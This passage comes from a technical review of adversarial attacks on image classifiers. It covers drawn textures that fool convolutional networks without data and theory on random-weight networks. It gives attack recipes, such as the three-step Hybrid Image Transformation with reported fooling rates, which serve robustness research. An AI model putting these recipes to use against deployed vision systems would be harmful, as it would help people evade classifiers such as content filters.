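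Co and colleagues also found that the network mislabeled many images under almost every pattern and many others under almost none. Perlin and Gabor noise affected largely the same images (the correlation was 0.89 to 0.92). The vulnerable group is larger because it includes images that the network mislabels even without a pattern, but the overlap still suggests that the two textures exploit much the same weakness.

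### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, tried two more textures from computer graphics. Simplex noise is similar to Perlin noise, but in two dimensions its grid is made of triangles instead of squares, which removes the visible bias towards certain directions. Worley noise scatters points over the image and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point, producing a texture of cells.

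The team used budgets of 0.0155, 0.031 and 0.0465 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4, 8 and 12 on a scale from 0 to 255. They kept the same settings for every ImageNet network and tested on all 50,000 validation images. At a budget of 12, the best Simplex variant had evasion rates of 50.7% on Inception v3, 61.2% on VGG-19 and 54.3% on ResNet-50. Worley noise with 100 points reached 63.4%, 62.1% and 61.6% on the same three networks. NASNet, a network designed by automated search, was the most resistant, with 36.2% for Simplex and 41.8% for Worley. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-category counterpart of CIFAR-100, rates at the same budget ranged from 17% to 39%.

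Yan and colleagues also compared their textures with the early data-free perturbations on VGG-19, at a budget of about 10. Simplex noise reached 55.2% and Worley noise 56.0%. Patterns from Fast Feature Fool reached 49.7% to 51.3%, and patterns from GD-UAP without any data reached 40.9% to 54.3%, depending on the surrogate. Both textures therefore did at least as well as methods that use a trained network's weights.

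That comparison suggests that the early data-free methods gained little from the particular features of their surrogates, and that much of what they found was a generic texture. The circle texture of Liu and colleagues supports this, since it came close to GD-UAP on VGG-16 without any optimisation. The same does not hold for later methods such as PSP-UAP, which changes more than 90% of VGG-19's labels at the same budget, far more than any drawn texture in these studies.

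### Stripes, checkerboards and circles

Zhang, Benz and colleagues, who used jigsaw images in place of photographs, also tested patterns that need no optimisation. They added horizontal stripes, vertical stripes or a checkerboard to images at a budget of 25.5 instead of the usual 10. Average accuracy over eight ImageNet networks was 67.3% under uniform random noise, 35.9% under horizontal stripes, 32.3% under vertical stripes and 25.3% under the checkerboard. The checkerboard reduced accuracy to 2.3% on MobileNet v2 and 3.1% on VGG-19, but only to 50.5% on SENet.

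The checkerboard lowered accuracy more than an earlier, more elaborate method did at the same perturbation budget. That method trains its own substitute network on a few images, then computes a separate perturbation for each image. It left the eight networks with an average accuracy of 31.2%.

Filtering out the photograph's fine detail before adding the checkerboard lowered accuracy further, to 20.8%. The combined change is no longer universal, because the filter removes different detail from each image. The filter also lowered accuracy when combined with uniform noise instead of the checkerboard, from 67.3% to 48.1%.

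Hybrid Image Transformation, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, introduced, builds on this combination. It has three steps:

1. Draw concentric circles (squares and rhombuses also work), shrink the drawing and repeat it in a 6 by 6 arrangement.
2. Blur the photograph, which keeps its broad shapes and loses its fine detail. Blur the drawing too, and subtract the blurred version from the original, which keeps only the lines.
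3. Add the blurred photograph to the lines, and clip the result so that no pixel value differs from the original photograph's by more than the budget.

As a formula, with x for the photograph, xₚ for the drawing, G for the blur and ∗ for the operation of applying it:

x_adv = clip( x∗G + λ(xₚ − xₚ∗G) )

The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments. Because of the clipping, the method can only partly replace the photograph's fine detail.

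Qilong Zhang and colleagues tested it on ten convolutional networks with 10,000 images that all ten had classified correctly, so the results exclude errors the networks make on clean images. On average, 88.7% of the images got a wrong label at a budget of 16, and 98.1% at 25.5. The best competing attack, which computes a new perturbation for every image on a trained ResNet-152, reached 88.8% on the other nine networks at a budget of 16.

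In a test more relevant to universal perturbations, the team skipped the blurring and only added the lines to the photograph. The average was still 84.7% at a budget of 16, so the fixed pattern accounts for nearly all of the effect.

Some details of the drawing matter a great deal. A single large set of circles, without blurring, reached only 58.9%, and repeating the set in smaller copies raised the rate to the full 84.7%. Circles also did better than squares and rhombuses, and they disturbed the activations halfway through the networks more. In a simpler experiment, noise with one random sign per row of pixels did better than noise with a separate random sign for each pixel.

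The team then replaced the drawn circles with the fine detail of real photographs. At a budget of 16, the detail from a photograph of a robin changed 25.7% of labels and that from a Norfolk terrier changed 33.1%. Detail from two photographs chosen for their rich texture changed 36.6% and 39.0%. The terrier's fur did much worse than the circles, though it should have done better if these attacks worked by adding evidence for another category.

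ResNet-152 labelled 75.8% of the images it got wrong as "shower curtain", and MobileNet v2 did so for 47.7%. "Shower curtain" was among the five most common wrong labels for nine of the ten networks. All ten networks learned from ImageNet, whose photographs of shower curtains often contain repeated circles. So the circles do imitate a learned category to some extent, although nobody designed them to.

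Perlin and Gabor noise resemble particular categories much less. Co and colleagues found that about 90% of Gabor patterns and about 80% of Perlin patterns pushed no more than roughly a tenth of images towards any one label. One exception was a Gabor pattern that sent 37.8% of the images it fooled to "window screen". Another Gabor pattern had almost the same evasion rate but sent only 6.0% to its most common label, "quilt", so a high evasion rate evidently doesn't require a pattern to resemble a particular category.

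### Single waves

The simplest drawn pattern is a single wave, which Tsuzuku and Sato tried because of their proof about linear convolutional networks. They choose one wave, scale it to the perturbation budget and add it to every colour channel. A 224 by 224 pixel image allows about 25,000 such waves.

To choose a wave, they made a heat map for each of four ImageNet networks, showing how often each wave changed the label on a small batch of images. They averaged the four maps and took the most effective wave. At a budget of 10, it changed 34.6% of labels on GoogLeNet, 38.7% on ResNet-50, 49.7% on VGG-16 and 36.8% on DenseNet. At a budget of 20, it changed between 62.3% and 76.3%. Replacing the smooth wave with hard-edged stripes raised the rate on GoogLeNet to 44.1% at a budget of 10, compared with 45.5% on the same copy of the network for the best universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli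 and colleagues had published. On the other three networks, the published perturbations led by 10 to 17 points.

To test whether any simple pattern would work, Tsuzuku and Sato changed one pixel by the largest possible amount instead of adding a wave. This changed almost no labels in any setting, whereas the heat maps for the CIFAR networks showed hundreds of effective waves.

The heat maps also showed that networks trained on ImageNet are most sensitive to waves of low and middle frequency and fairly robust to the highest frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato split six of the perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues into their component waves and found that the perturbations were concentrated in a similar range, although the algorithm that made them does not take frequency into account.

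Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) published similar maps in the same period, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They held the Euclidean norm of each wave fixed and recorded the network's error. On an ordinary ResNet-50, waves with a norm of 15.7 (pixel values scaled from 0 to 1) could push ImageNet accuracy below 30%, and certain waves with a norm of 24 pushed it below 10%. In a 224 by 224 image, a norm of 15.7 typically changes pixel values by about 10 on the scale of 0 to 255 if the norm covers all three colour channels together, or about 18 if it covers each one separately. The wave's peaks are about 40% higher than these typical changes.

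Yin and colleagues, like Tsuzuku and Sato, found that networks are weak against stripes of intermediate width. Their results on high frequencies disagree less than they seem to. Yin and colleagues describe the ordinary network as highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato found robustness to high ones. But the ImageNet maps by Yin and colleagues only cover waves with up to 31 cycles across the image, and an image of that size can hold up to 112.

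The table lists the main results for drawn patterns. The rows use different measures, so the comparison with random noise in the last column is more informative than comparing the rows with each other.

| Pattern | Budget | Target | Measure | Result (%) | Random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor, random settings (median) | 16 | Inception v3 | Error, including clean error | 49.1 | 27.0 |
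| Perlin, random settings (median) | 16 | Inception v3 | Error, including clean error | 57.7 | 27.0 |
| Perlin, tuned with 500 images | 16 | Inception v3 | Error, including clean error | 72.9 | 27.0 |
| Worley, 100 points | 12 | Inception v3 | Error, including clean error | 63.4 | – |
| Checkerboard | 25.5 | Eight networks, average | Error | 74.7 | 32.7 |
| Repeated circles, no blurring | 16 | Ten networks, average | Error on images classified correctly before | 84.7 | – |
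| Hybrid Image Transformation | 16 | Ten networks, average | Error on images classified correctly before | 88.7 | – |
| One wave for all four networks | 10 | Four networks, range | Fooling rate | 34.6–49.7 | 8.2–11.5 |
| One wave for all four networks | 20 | Four networks, range | Fooling rate | 62.3–76.3 | 14.9–19.7 |

### How training changes the weak frequencies

Yin and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture but different training. They trained one normally, one on images with added random noise (Gaussian augmentation), and one on adversarial examples (adversarial training). On CIFAR-10, the last two were far more robust than the first to high-frequency waves but less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. On images with random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

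Broad, natural corruptions show the same trend. On ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation raised ResNet-50's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered its accuracy on foggy images from 57.2% to 47.4%. Fog changes an image mostly at low frequencies.

Training on adversarial examples seems to protect a network against fine patterns but leave it exposed to coarse ones, probably because those examples consist mostly of fine detail. Co and colleagues found that wider stripes made Gabor noise more effective on every network, and that the relationship was strongest on the adversarially trained one. Thin bands made Perlin noise more effective on ordinary networks, but the adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to broad bands. Qilong Zhang and colleagues needed larger circles to get the best results on defended networks.

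A pattern's arrangement matters as well as its frequencies. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, it became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) give a more general measure in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They take the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input, which shows how much each pixel affects the output, and split it into spatial frequencies. By this measure, the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. The paper also shows that adding a penalty during training can change these frequencies.

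### The target's training and the designer's choices

Networks with different weights and designs respond to the same drawn textures, so a pattern can transfer to many networks without containing features copied from a trained one.

The attacked networks may be responding to these patterns through filters they learned from photographs, which in the early layers often look like Gabor patches, so the patterns do not show that the weakness comes from architecture. Co and colleagues describe procedural noise as a collection of low-level features to which trained networks respond strongly. They attribute the similar results across networks to shared training data and learning algorithms as well as to shared convolutional layers.

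Adversarially trained networks were harder to fool than ordinary networks of the same design. The strongest Perlin pattern raised the error of Inception-ResNet v2 by 38 percentage points and that of its adversarially trained copy by 26. Hybrid Image Transformation fooled the ordinary Inception v3 on 90.4% of images and two adversarially trained versions on 61% to 62%. The gap was largest for ResNet-152, where the ordinary network mislabelled 87.6% of images and an adversarially trained one mislabelled 20.7%, up from 14.5% before the attack. The team had picked the circle size that worked best against such defences, so a poor choice of pattern probably doesn't explain the drop.

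This shows that a convolutional network need not be vulnerable to drawn patterns, but it is weaker evidence about where the vulnerability comes from. Ordinary training may create it, or convolution may make a network sensitive to stripes from the start, with ordinary training leaving that sensitivity in place and adversarial training removing it.

Another result from Yin and colleagues makes it harder to separate low-level sensitivity from learned class features. They trained ImageNet networks on images stripped of everything except fine detail, and the networks reached more than 50% accuracy using patterns that are almost invisible to people. Fine detail therefore helps to identify categories, and training on photographs would encourage a network to use it. Stripes and checkerboards may work by masking this detail, in which case they would be an attack on learned features even though they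 contain none themselves.

The designers also used knowledge of trained networks. Co and colleagues chose Perlin and Gabor noise because they resemble universal perturbations, especially those that other researchers had computed by attacking the early layers of trained networks. Qilong Zhang and colleagues took the idea of dense, repeated, uniform shapes from published experiments on trained networks. Tsuzuku and Sato reported fooling rates for one of the best of about 25,000 waves on the networks they attacked, and an arbitrary wave would fool them less often.

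Their choice of waves in general is better evidence for the architectural explanation, because they derived it from the structure of convolution before running any tests. The median result for Co and colleagues' random patterns also reflects fairly little tuning, though people did choose the family of patterns.

The ImageNet targets in all these experiments are convolutional networks with designs from 2018 or earlier. Tsuzuku and Sato's proof does not cover vision transformers, so testing drawn stripes on a transformer trained on the same photographs would help show why the stripes work. If they fooled it as often as they fool a convolutional network, the photographs would be the more likely cause, and if they had little effect, convolution would be. Lee and colleagues found a low fooling rate on the transformer DeiT3, which suggests that convolution is the cause, but this is weak evidence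 about drawn stripes because they optimised their pattern on DeiT3 itself.

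## What theory says about networks with random weights

If architecture alone makes convolutional networks weak against simple patterns, they should have some of that weakness before training, when their weights are random. Random weights follow a known distribution, so mathematicians can prove things about untrained networks that they can't yet prove about trained ones. Since 2020 they have shown that random networks of many kinds have adversarial examples very close to almost any input. Each proof concerns a single network, though, so it doesn't show that a perturbation made for one network would also work on another.

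Most of the theorems are about networks with a single output number, whose sign is the label.

### Why a short step changes the label

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/√k) × Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ · x)

The sum runs over the k hidden units. The input x has d entries, most of them around 1 in size, so its Euclidean length is about √d. Each unit has a weight vector wₗ of d random numbers, scaled so that its length is about 1, and an output weight aₗ chosen at random to be +1 or −1. ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU.

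Each product wₗ · x is a random number of size about 1. The sum adds k such terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about √k. The factor 1/√k then makes the output about 1 in size.

The gradient with respect to x also has a length of about 1:

∇f(x) = (1/√k) × Σ aₗ ψ′(wₗ · x) wₗ

This is a sum of k vectors with random directions and lengths of about 1, so the same cancellation applies.

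A step of length t along the gradient changes the output by about t times the gradient's length, so a step of length about 1 in the right direction takes the output past zero and flips the label. The input has length √d, so this step is about 1/√d of the input. That is 1.8% for a 32 by 32 colour image, where d is 3,072, and 0.26% for a 224 by 224 colour image. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were larger, at about 4% of the size of an image.

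The argument works only if the gradient stays nearly the same along the step. For smooth activation functions, Bubeck and colleagues show that a step of length t changes the gradient by at most about t/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network is therefore almost linear over distances much smaller than the input's norm, as Goodfellow had proposed. ReLU has a kink at zero, so it needs a separate proof.

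A random direction is far less effective because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A step of length t in that direction changes the output by about t/√d, and flipping the label would take a step about as long as the input.

Bubeck and colleagues also point out that, for ReLU, the attacker could replace the gradient with the vector Σ aₗwₗ, which does not depend on the input. So a random network of this kind has a direction that works for nearly all inputs. Because about half the units are active for any given input, this vector is about 45 degrees from the gradient at a typical input. The gradients at two unrelated inputs are about 60 degrees apart, much closer than two random vectors would be.

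The perturbations that lower a positive output therefore lie on one side of a plane, and those that raise a negative output lie on the other. A linear classifier could predict the input's original label from the perturbation alone. But a single fixed vector can flip only one of the two labels, because the attacker has to subtract it from inputs with a positive output and add it to inputs with a negative one.

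### The theorems for fully connected networks

The first results concerned fully connected networks, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that an attacker who follows the gradient in very small steps flips the label within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. Earlier results applied to any classifier because they derived adversarial examples from the geometry of the input distribution.

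Bubeck and colleagues removed the need for narrowing layers, but only for networks with one hidden layer, and showed that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. Their result holds for smooth activation functions with any number of hidden units up to nearly exponential in the input dimension d, and for ReLU when the number of hidden units is somewhat larger than d and well below exp(d^0.24).

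*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the single-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The layers can have very different widths, as long as the narrowest is at least as wide as a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. The required step is still of order ‖x‖/√d, but the constant grows exponentially with depth.

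They also proved that the result fails for very deep networks. If the depth grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes almost the same output for every input, so a perturbation cannot flip its label. A random network's sensitivity therefore depends on its architecture, and nobody had worked out how sensitivity declines between these two extremes.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any continuous activation function, for networks with one or several hidden layers. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, whereas earlier proofs had shown this everywhere around the input. They prove that, as the input and the layers grow without bound, the chance that a step along the gradient flips the label approaches 1 while the step's length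 relative to the input approaches 0.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks took longer to analyze because the same few weights recur at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with no upper limit on width. For activation functions that are symmetric about zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent, only the first layer has to be convolutional and random, and the other layers can be anything that doesn't depend on it. The proof does not show how to find the examples.

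*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), the most recent result, proves that in a convolutional network with random weights, one gradient step flips the label with a probability of at least 95%. Relative to the input, the step is about as short as in the fully connected case, which is essentially the shortest possible. The proof requires a fixed depth, a smooth activation function (which excludes ReLU) and a number of channels that doesn't grow too much from layer to layer. Channels are the separate numbers a layer holds at each position, such as the red, green and blue values of a pixel.

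The theorems for convolutional networks are a poor match for real image classifiers. Daniely and Mehalel assume that every layer, including the input, has at least a constant times log n channels, where n is the number of positions. A photograph has only three channels, and most image classifiers widen sharply after the input. Daniely's distance bound also depends on the number of input channels, and with three it is no better than about a third of the image's length, even ignoring constants. Adversarial examples probably exist in random versions of ordinary classifiers too, but these theorems do not prove it.

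### Networks that stay close to their random weights

One body of theory connects random networks to trained ones by studying networks so wide that training hardly moves any single weight. Write θ for all the weights and θ₀ for their random starting values. For small changes in the weights, the output is close to

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θ f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in the weights. Training it depends on the data only through the products

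K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x; θ₀) · ∇_θ f(x′; θ₀)

which measure how much a training step on the input x′ changes the output for x. K is the neural tangent kernel. As the layers become infinitely wide, K stops depending on the particular random weights and depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights. Researchers call training in which the weights stay close enough for this approximation lazy training.

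Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, showed that lazily trained networks, whose weights stay close to their random starting values, remain vulnerable to small perturbations. They studied ReLU networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of m units, with m between about d^2.4 and about exp(d^0.24). Training could move each unit's weight vector by up to a constant divided by √m. With high probability, one gradient step about 1/√d times as long as a given input flips its label for every network within that range. This holds whatever data or training algorithm moved the weights, so adversarial training does not help unless it moves them further. For inputs of length 1 from any distribution, perturbations of length about 1/√d can make each of these networks wrong on at least 90% of inputs.

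Wang and colleagues found in experiments that robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, rose as they allowed the weights to move further from their starting values. This result agrees with the theorem and matters for real networks.

### Why existence does not imply transfer

An attacker can change a random network's label by following its gradient, but that gradient depends on the network's weights. Montanari and Wu computed its distribution for a network with one hidden layer. Apart from a small part along the input x, the gradient is a Gaussian vector with no favoured direction. The gradients of two networks with independent random weights are therefore nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, as independent random vectors are.

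The cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients is typically about 1/√d, or 0.018 for a 32 by 32 colour image. A unit step that changes the first network's output by 1 therefore changes the second's by about 0.018, and could raise or lower it. The theorems guarantee that both networks have adversarial examples near the same input, but the two perturbations are nearly orthogonal. This is also true of the direction that Bubeck and colleagues found, which is universal across inputs but specific to one network.

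De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a related result for random networks with infinitely wide layers, which can include convolution, pooling and skip connections. Suppose an attacker chooses an input x and a direction v without knowing the target's random weights. The chance that moving x a distance r along v changes the label is at most

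(1 + 2M/π) × r/‖x‖, where M = √(pixels in the input / pixels in the last layer before the output stage)

A perturbation computed on another, independent random network is such a direction, so the formula limits transfer between the two networks. Without pooling, M is 1, and a perturbation with 4% of the input's length can change the label in at most 6.5% of cases. Random noise changes the label more often than that on trained ImageNet networks.

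With pooling, the guarantee is much weaker. A network that reduces a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid has M = 32, and the same perturbation could change the label in up to 85% of cases. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it is consistent with pooling making perturbations transfer but does not prove it.

Lazy training does not make perturbations transfer between fully connected networks either. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, where inputs have length 1, the gradient of a random network has length about √d. Training moves the weights of each of the m hidden units by at most a constant divided by √m, and each unit's contribution to the output is scaled by 1/√m. Training can therefore change the gradient by only about a constant, plus a small amount from units that switch on or off, and this is small compared with √d when d is large. Two networks that start from independent random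 weights would keep nearly orthogonal gradients even after lazy training on the same photographs.

Perturbations do transfer between real networks, at rates of 39% to 74% in the first experiments on ImageNet, so something in those networks must create common directions that are absent from this theory. The cause could be training that moves the weights far from their starting values, or an architecture that favours certain directions whatever the weights are.

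### How an architecture can create common directions

Fully connected networks with random weights favour no input direction, and so no pattern of pixels, because rotating every input in the same way leaves the distribution of networks unchanged. Daniely proved a weaker symmetry for convolutional networks, in which the rotation can only mix the channels at each position. This makes all mixtures of colours equivalent, but not stripes, blobs and checkerboards, so an architecture could favour some of these patterns.

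Convolution with random weights does not by itself seem to favor any frequency. Take a filter with n independent random weights of mean zero and variance s². Its response to a wave is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by a complex number of size 1, so the average squared response is ns² at every frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that the most sensitive directions of a linear convolutional network are waves, but with random weights the most sensitive wave differs from one network to the next. Daniely and Mehalel proved a stronger result for a single random layer whose input channels outnumber its output channels by at least a certain constant factor. The layer's maximum amplification of patterns at each frequency lies between the same two fixed constants, so no frequency dominates.

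Pooling does discriminate between frequencies. A pooling layer combines neighbouring values and keeps only one position in every few, and the filter that combines them is the same in every network with that design. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, described its effect with a simplified linear model. They write the input x as a list of D Fourier coefficients, one for each wave, and the network as

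f(x) = θᵀ A (m ⊙ φ ⊙ x)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. φ is the response of a stack of convolutional layers to each wave, with random entries of variance σ_φ². m is the response of the fixed pooling filter. A describes what happens when pooling keeps one position in every S: sets of S different waves become indistinguishable, and A adds them together and divides by √S. θ holds the random weights of the last layer, with variance σ_θ².

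The covariance of the gradient follows in three steps.

1. The gradient with respect to wave i is mᵢ φᵢ θᵢ′ / √S, where i′ is the position to which A sends wave i.
2. For two different waves i and j, the average product of their gradients over random weights is zero, because φᵢ and φⱼ are independent and average to zero.
3. For a single wave, the average square is mᵢ² σ_φ² σ_θ² / S.

The covariance matrix is therefore proportional to diag(m²), which has the squared pooling responses on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The published formula omits the factor 1/S, which does not affect the ranking of the waves. On average, random networks with this design respond most strongly to the waves that the pooling filter lets through.

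For example, averaging pairs of neighbouring pixels leaves a uniform area unchanged. It reduces the squared response to 85% for stripes that repeat every eight pixels, 50% for every four, and zero for every two. This fits Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that trained ImageNet networks are fairly robust to the highest frequencies, although training on photographs could produce the same pattern.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define an architecture's neural anisotropy directions as a set of orthogonal directions in input space, ranked by how readily the network separates data along them. No formula exists for real networks, so the team drew random weights many times, computed the gradient each time, averaged the pairwise products of its entries, and took the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. This requires no images or training.

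The directions differ between architectures. When split into frequencies, ResNet-18's directions look like combs of spikes, and DenseNet-121's are not ordered from coarse to fine. If these directions cause transfer, it should be strongest between networks of the same design, as it was in the first experiments on universal perturbations.

### Tests of the favoured directions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data that a straight boundary can separate. Each example consists of a direction v, added with a plus or minus sign according to the label, and strong random noise in all other directions:

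x = εyv + w

Here y is the label (+1 or −1), ε is the strength of the signal and w is the noise. The team made one such dataset of 32 by 32 greyscale images for each of many waves v. Each dataset had 10,000 training examples, a signal strength of 1 and noise of 3. They then trained a fresh copy of each network on every dataset.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, solved all of these tasks perfectly. The convolutional networks classified new examples well only for certain waves, and DenseNet did so for just a few. All of them except LeNet reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training examples in every case, but for the waves they classified poorly, the networks had memorised the noise.

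When the team removed all pooling layers, the networks performed about equally well on different frequencies. Removing pooling gives a network more capacity to memorise, so excess capacity can't explain the original failures. In the linear model, pooling can cause these failures in two ways. It can merge waves, so that noise from one covers the signal in another. Even where no information is lost, training is slow along directions that the pooling filter weakens.

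The team then replaced the waves with each network's favoured directions, computed from its random weights before any training. These directions predicted what the networks could learn: accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last. It fell earliest in the architectures whose gradient covariance was most concentrated, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

Two experiments used more realistic data, the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the first, the team slightly changed every training image so that two consecutive favoured directions encoded the correct label, then trained a ResNet-18 on the changed images and tested it on unmodified ones. When the added signal lay along the first directions, accuracy was very low because the network had relied on the signal and ignored most of the real content. When it lay along the last directions, the network learned from the photographs almost as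 if the signal were absent.

In the second experiment, the team reversed the order of each image's components, so that the component along a network's first direction moved to its last. This rotates the data without destroying any information. Networks trained on the rotated images still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was much lower.

These experiments make it harder to separate architecture from learned features as explanations of transfer. The architecture influences which features a network learns from the data, so two networks could learn the same features partly because they have the same structure. However, the experiments measured learning, not attacks, and nearly all used data with no labelling errors. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit these directions, but they did not test this.

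### How much a common direction helps an attacker

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of an architecture's average squared gradient is spread evenly over 100 of the 3,072 directions of a small colour image. Each of those 100 directions then has 0.9% of the total, compared with 0.033% if all 3,072 had equal shares. The average squared response to a step along one of them is therefore about 28 times as large as it would be with equal shares (0.009 × 3,072 ≈ 27.6), and the response itself is about 5.3 times as large.

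With an output and a gradient of about 1, as in the network of Bubeck and colleagues, flipping a label takes a step of about 55 units in an arbitrary direction, which is the length of the whole input. Along one of the 100 favoured directions it takes about 10.5 units, or 19% of the input's length, and no mixture of those directions would do better on average. With a budget of 4%, or 2.2 units, a step along a favoured direction would shift the output by about 0.2, enough to change the label only for inputs already near the boundary. In this example, the architecture would help the attacker a good deal but would not account for high fooling rates. A stronger concentration in the favoured directions, or training that amplifies them, would change that.

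The covariance also doesn't give the sign of a step's effect. The average gradient in the linear pooling model is zero, so a step along a favoured direction raises the output of about half of all random networks and lowers that of the other half. In a two-class classifier, the attacker can't tell in advance which label the step will make more likely.

This matters much less for changing labels when there are many categories. A classifier with 1,000 categories computes 1,000 scores, and the step changes each by a different amount. After a large step, the label stays the same only if its score is still the highest. If the changes are unrelated to the categories, the chance of that is about one in a thousand. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which score will rise, as long as they know the scores will change a lot.

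Reaching a chosen label is harder, because one particular score has to rise above all the others. By the same reasoning, the chance is again about one in a thousand. So a direction that comes only from the architecture could produce a high fooling rate, but it would send different networks to different wrong labels. Random responses are not a good explanation when different networks give the same wrong label, as nine of ten did with "shower curtain" for the repeated circles.

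### From random to trained networks

De Palma and colleagues proved that in random networks, the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example is at least about 1/√n of the size of the input, where n is the number of input values. Their experiments matched the prediction from about n = 100 upwards. Training the networks barely changed the distances on MNIST but reduced them by about a factor of three on CIFAR-10. They attribute the CIFAR-10 reduction to the nature of the data.

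Training therefore made the CIFAR-10 networks more fragile, but the random networks already had adversarial examples at distances of the same order of magnitude. Daniely and Schacham got a similar result in a small experiment. They trained fully connected networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, and scaled the images to a length of 28 so that the predicted distance for random networks is about 1. For most of 1,000 examples, they found an adversarial example within a few units.

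A similar distance does not imply the same cause. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and so have adversarial examples for the same reason as random ones. According to the theory of lazy training, they do, but only if their weights hardly move during training. Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy increased as the weights moved further, which suggests that the explanation does not hold beyond that range.

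In adversarial reprogramming, an attacker adds a single pattern to the input that makes a network perform a new task while its weights stay the same. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, proved that this is possible for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer no wider than the input, on a simple class of artificial data. In their experiments, it worked on deeper untrained networks too, provided the normalisation layers had suitable starting values. They also proved that training on certain datasets can make reprogramming fail. A fixed pattern can thus control a network that has learned nothing, but it may not work on the same network after training.

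## Experiments with untrained and barely trained surrogates

The theorems don't establish whether a pattern that disturbs a network with random weights would also disturb a trained one. No published study appears to have tested this directly by computing a universal perturbation on an untrained network, adding it to photographs and counting how many labels change on trained networks.

Such a test would fit most naturally in an ablation table, where researchers remove or replace one part of a method at a time. Lee and colleagues varied the noise, crops, transformations, weighting and number of layers in PSP-UAP, and *Fast Feature Fool* tests different starting patterns. But all the surrogates in both papers had trained weights, including the two newer ones that Lee and colleagues added, the transformer DeiT3 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B.

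The closest existing experiments are on adversarial reprogramming. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that it was easy to find patterns that made trained ImageNet networks classify handwritten digits. When the same architectures had random weights, the optimisation was difficult and usually reached a much lower accuracy. Only the random-weight ResNet V2 50 did about as well as the trained networks.

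The paper suggests that random weights may simply be badly scaled. In support of this, Englert and Lazić later succeeded with well-chosen starting values for the normalisation layers, which rescale activations as they pass through the network. Both groups optimised the pattern for the random network itself, so their results do not measure transfer. But the results show that a careless version of the missing test could fail for reasons unrelated to architecture.

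### How to run the missing test

The activation loss of GD-UAP suits an untrained network, because it needs neither labels nor images. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Draw random weights for an ImageNet architecture from the distribution that normally starts its training. Set the normalisation layers with random noise, because photographs would bring in data.
2. Compute a pattern that maximises the activations of every layer, at a budget of 10.
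3. Add the pattern to validation photographs and record the fooling rate on several trained networks.
4. Repeat with many different sets of random weights, and report the spread as well as the mean.

Ordinary random noise is too weak a baseline for a pattern made from an untrained network, because the pattern may well contain stripes or blobs, and drawn stripes already fool trained networks without any surrogate. A fairer baseline is noise with the same spectrum, made by splitting the pattern into waves, shifting each one by a random amount without changing its strength, and adding them up again. If the original pattern does no better than this scrambled version, the untrained network has contributed only a mixture of frequencies.

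Scrambling pushes some pixels over the budget, and clipping them alters the spectrum. Scaling down the amplitude of the whole pattern instead would make the baseline unfairly weak. The experimenter would have to alternate between clipping the pixels and restoring the spectrum until the baseline nearly met the budget and nearly matched the original spectrum.

The same loss should also be run on trained copies of each network to check whether the objective works at all on that architecture. Another useful surrogate would be a trained network with its weights shuffled within each layer. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys the learned filters, so this surrogate would help distinguish a problem of scale from a lack of learned features.

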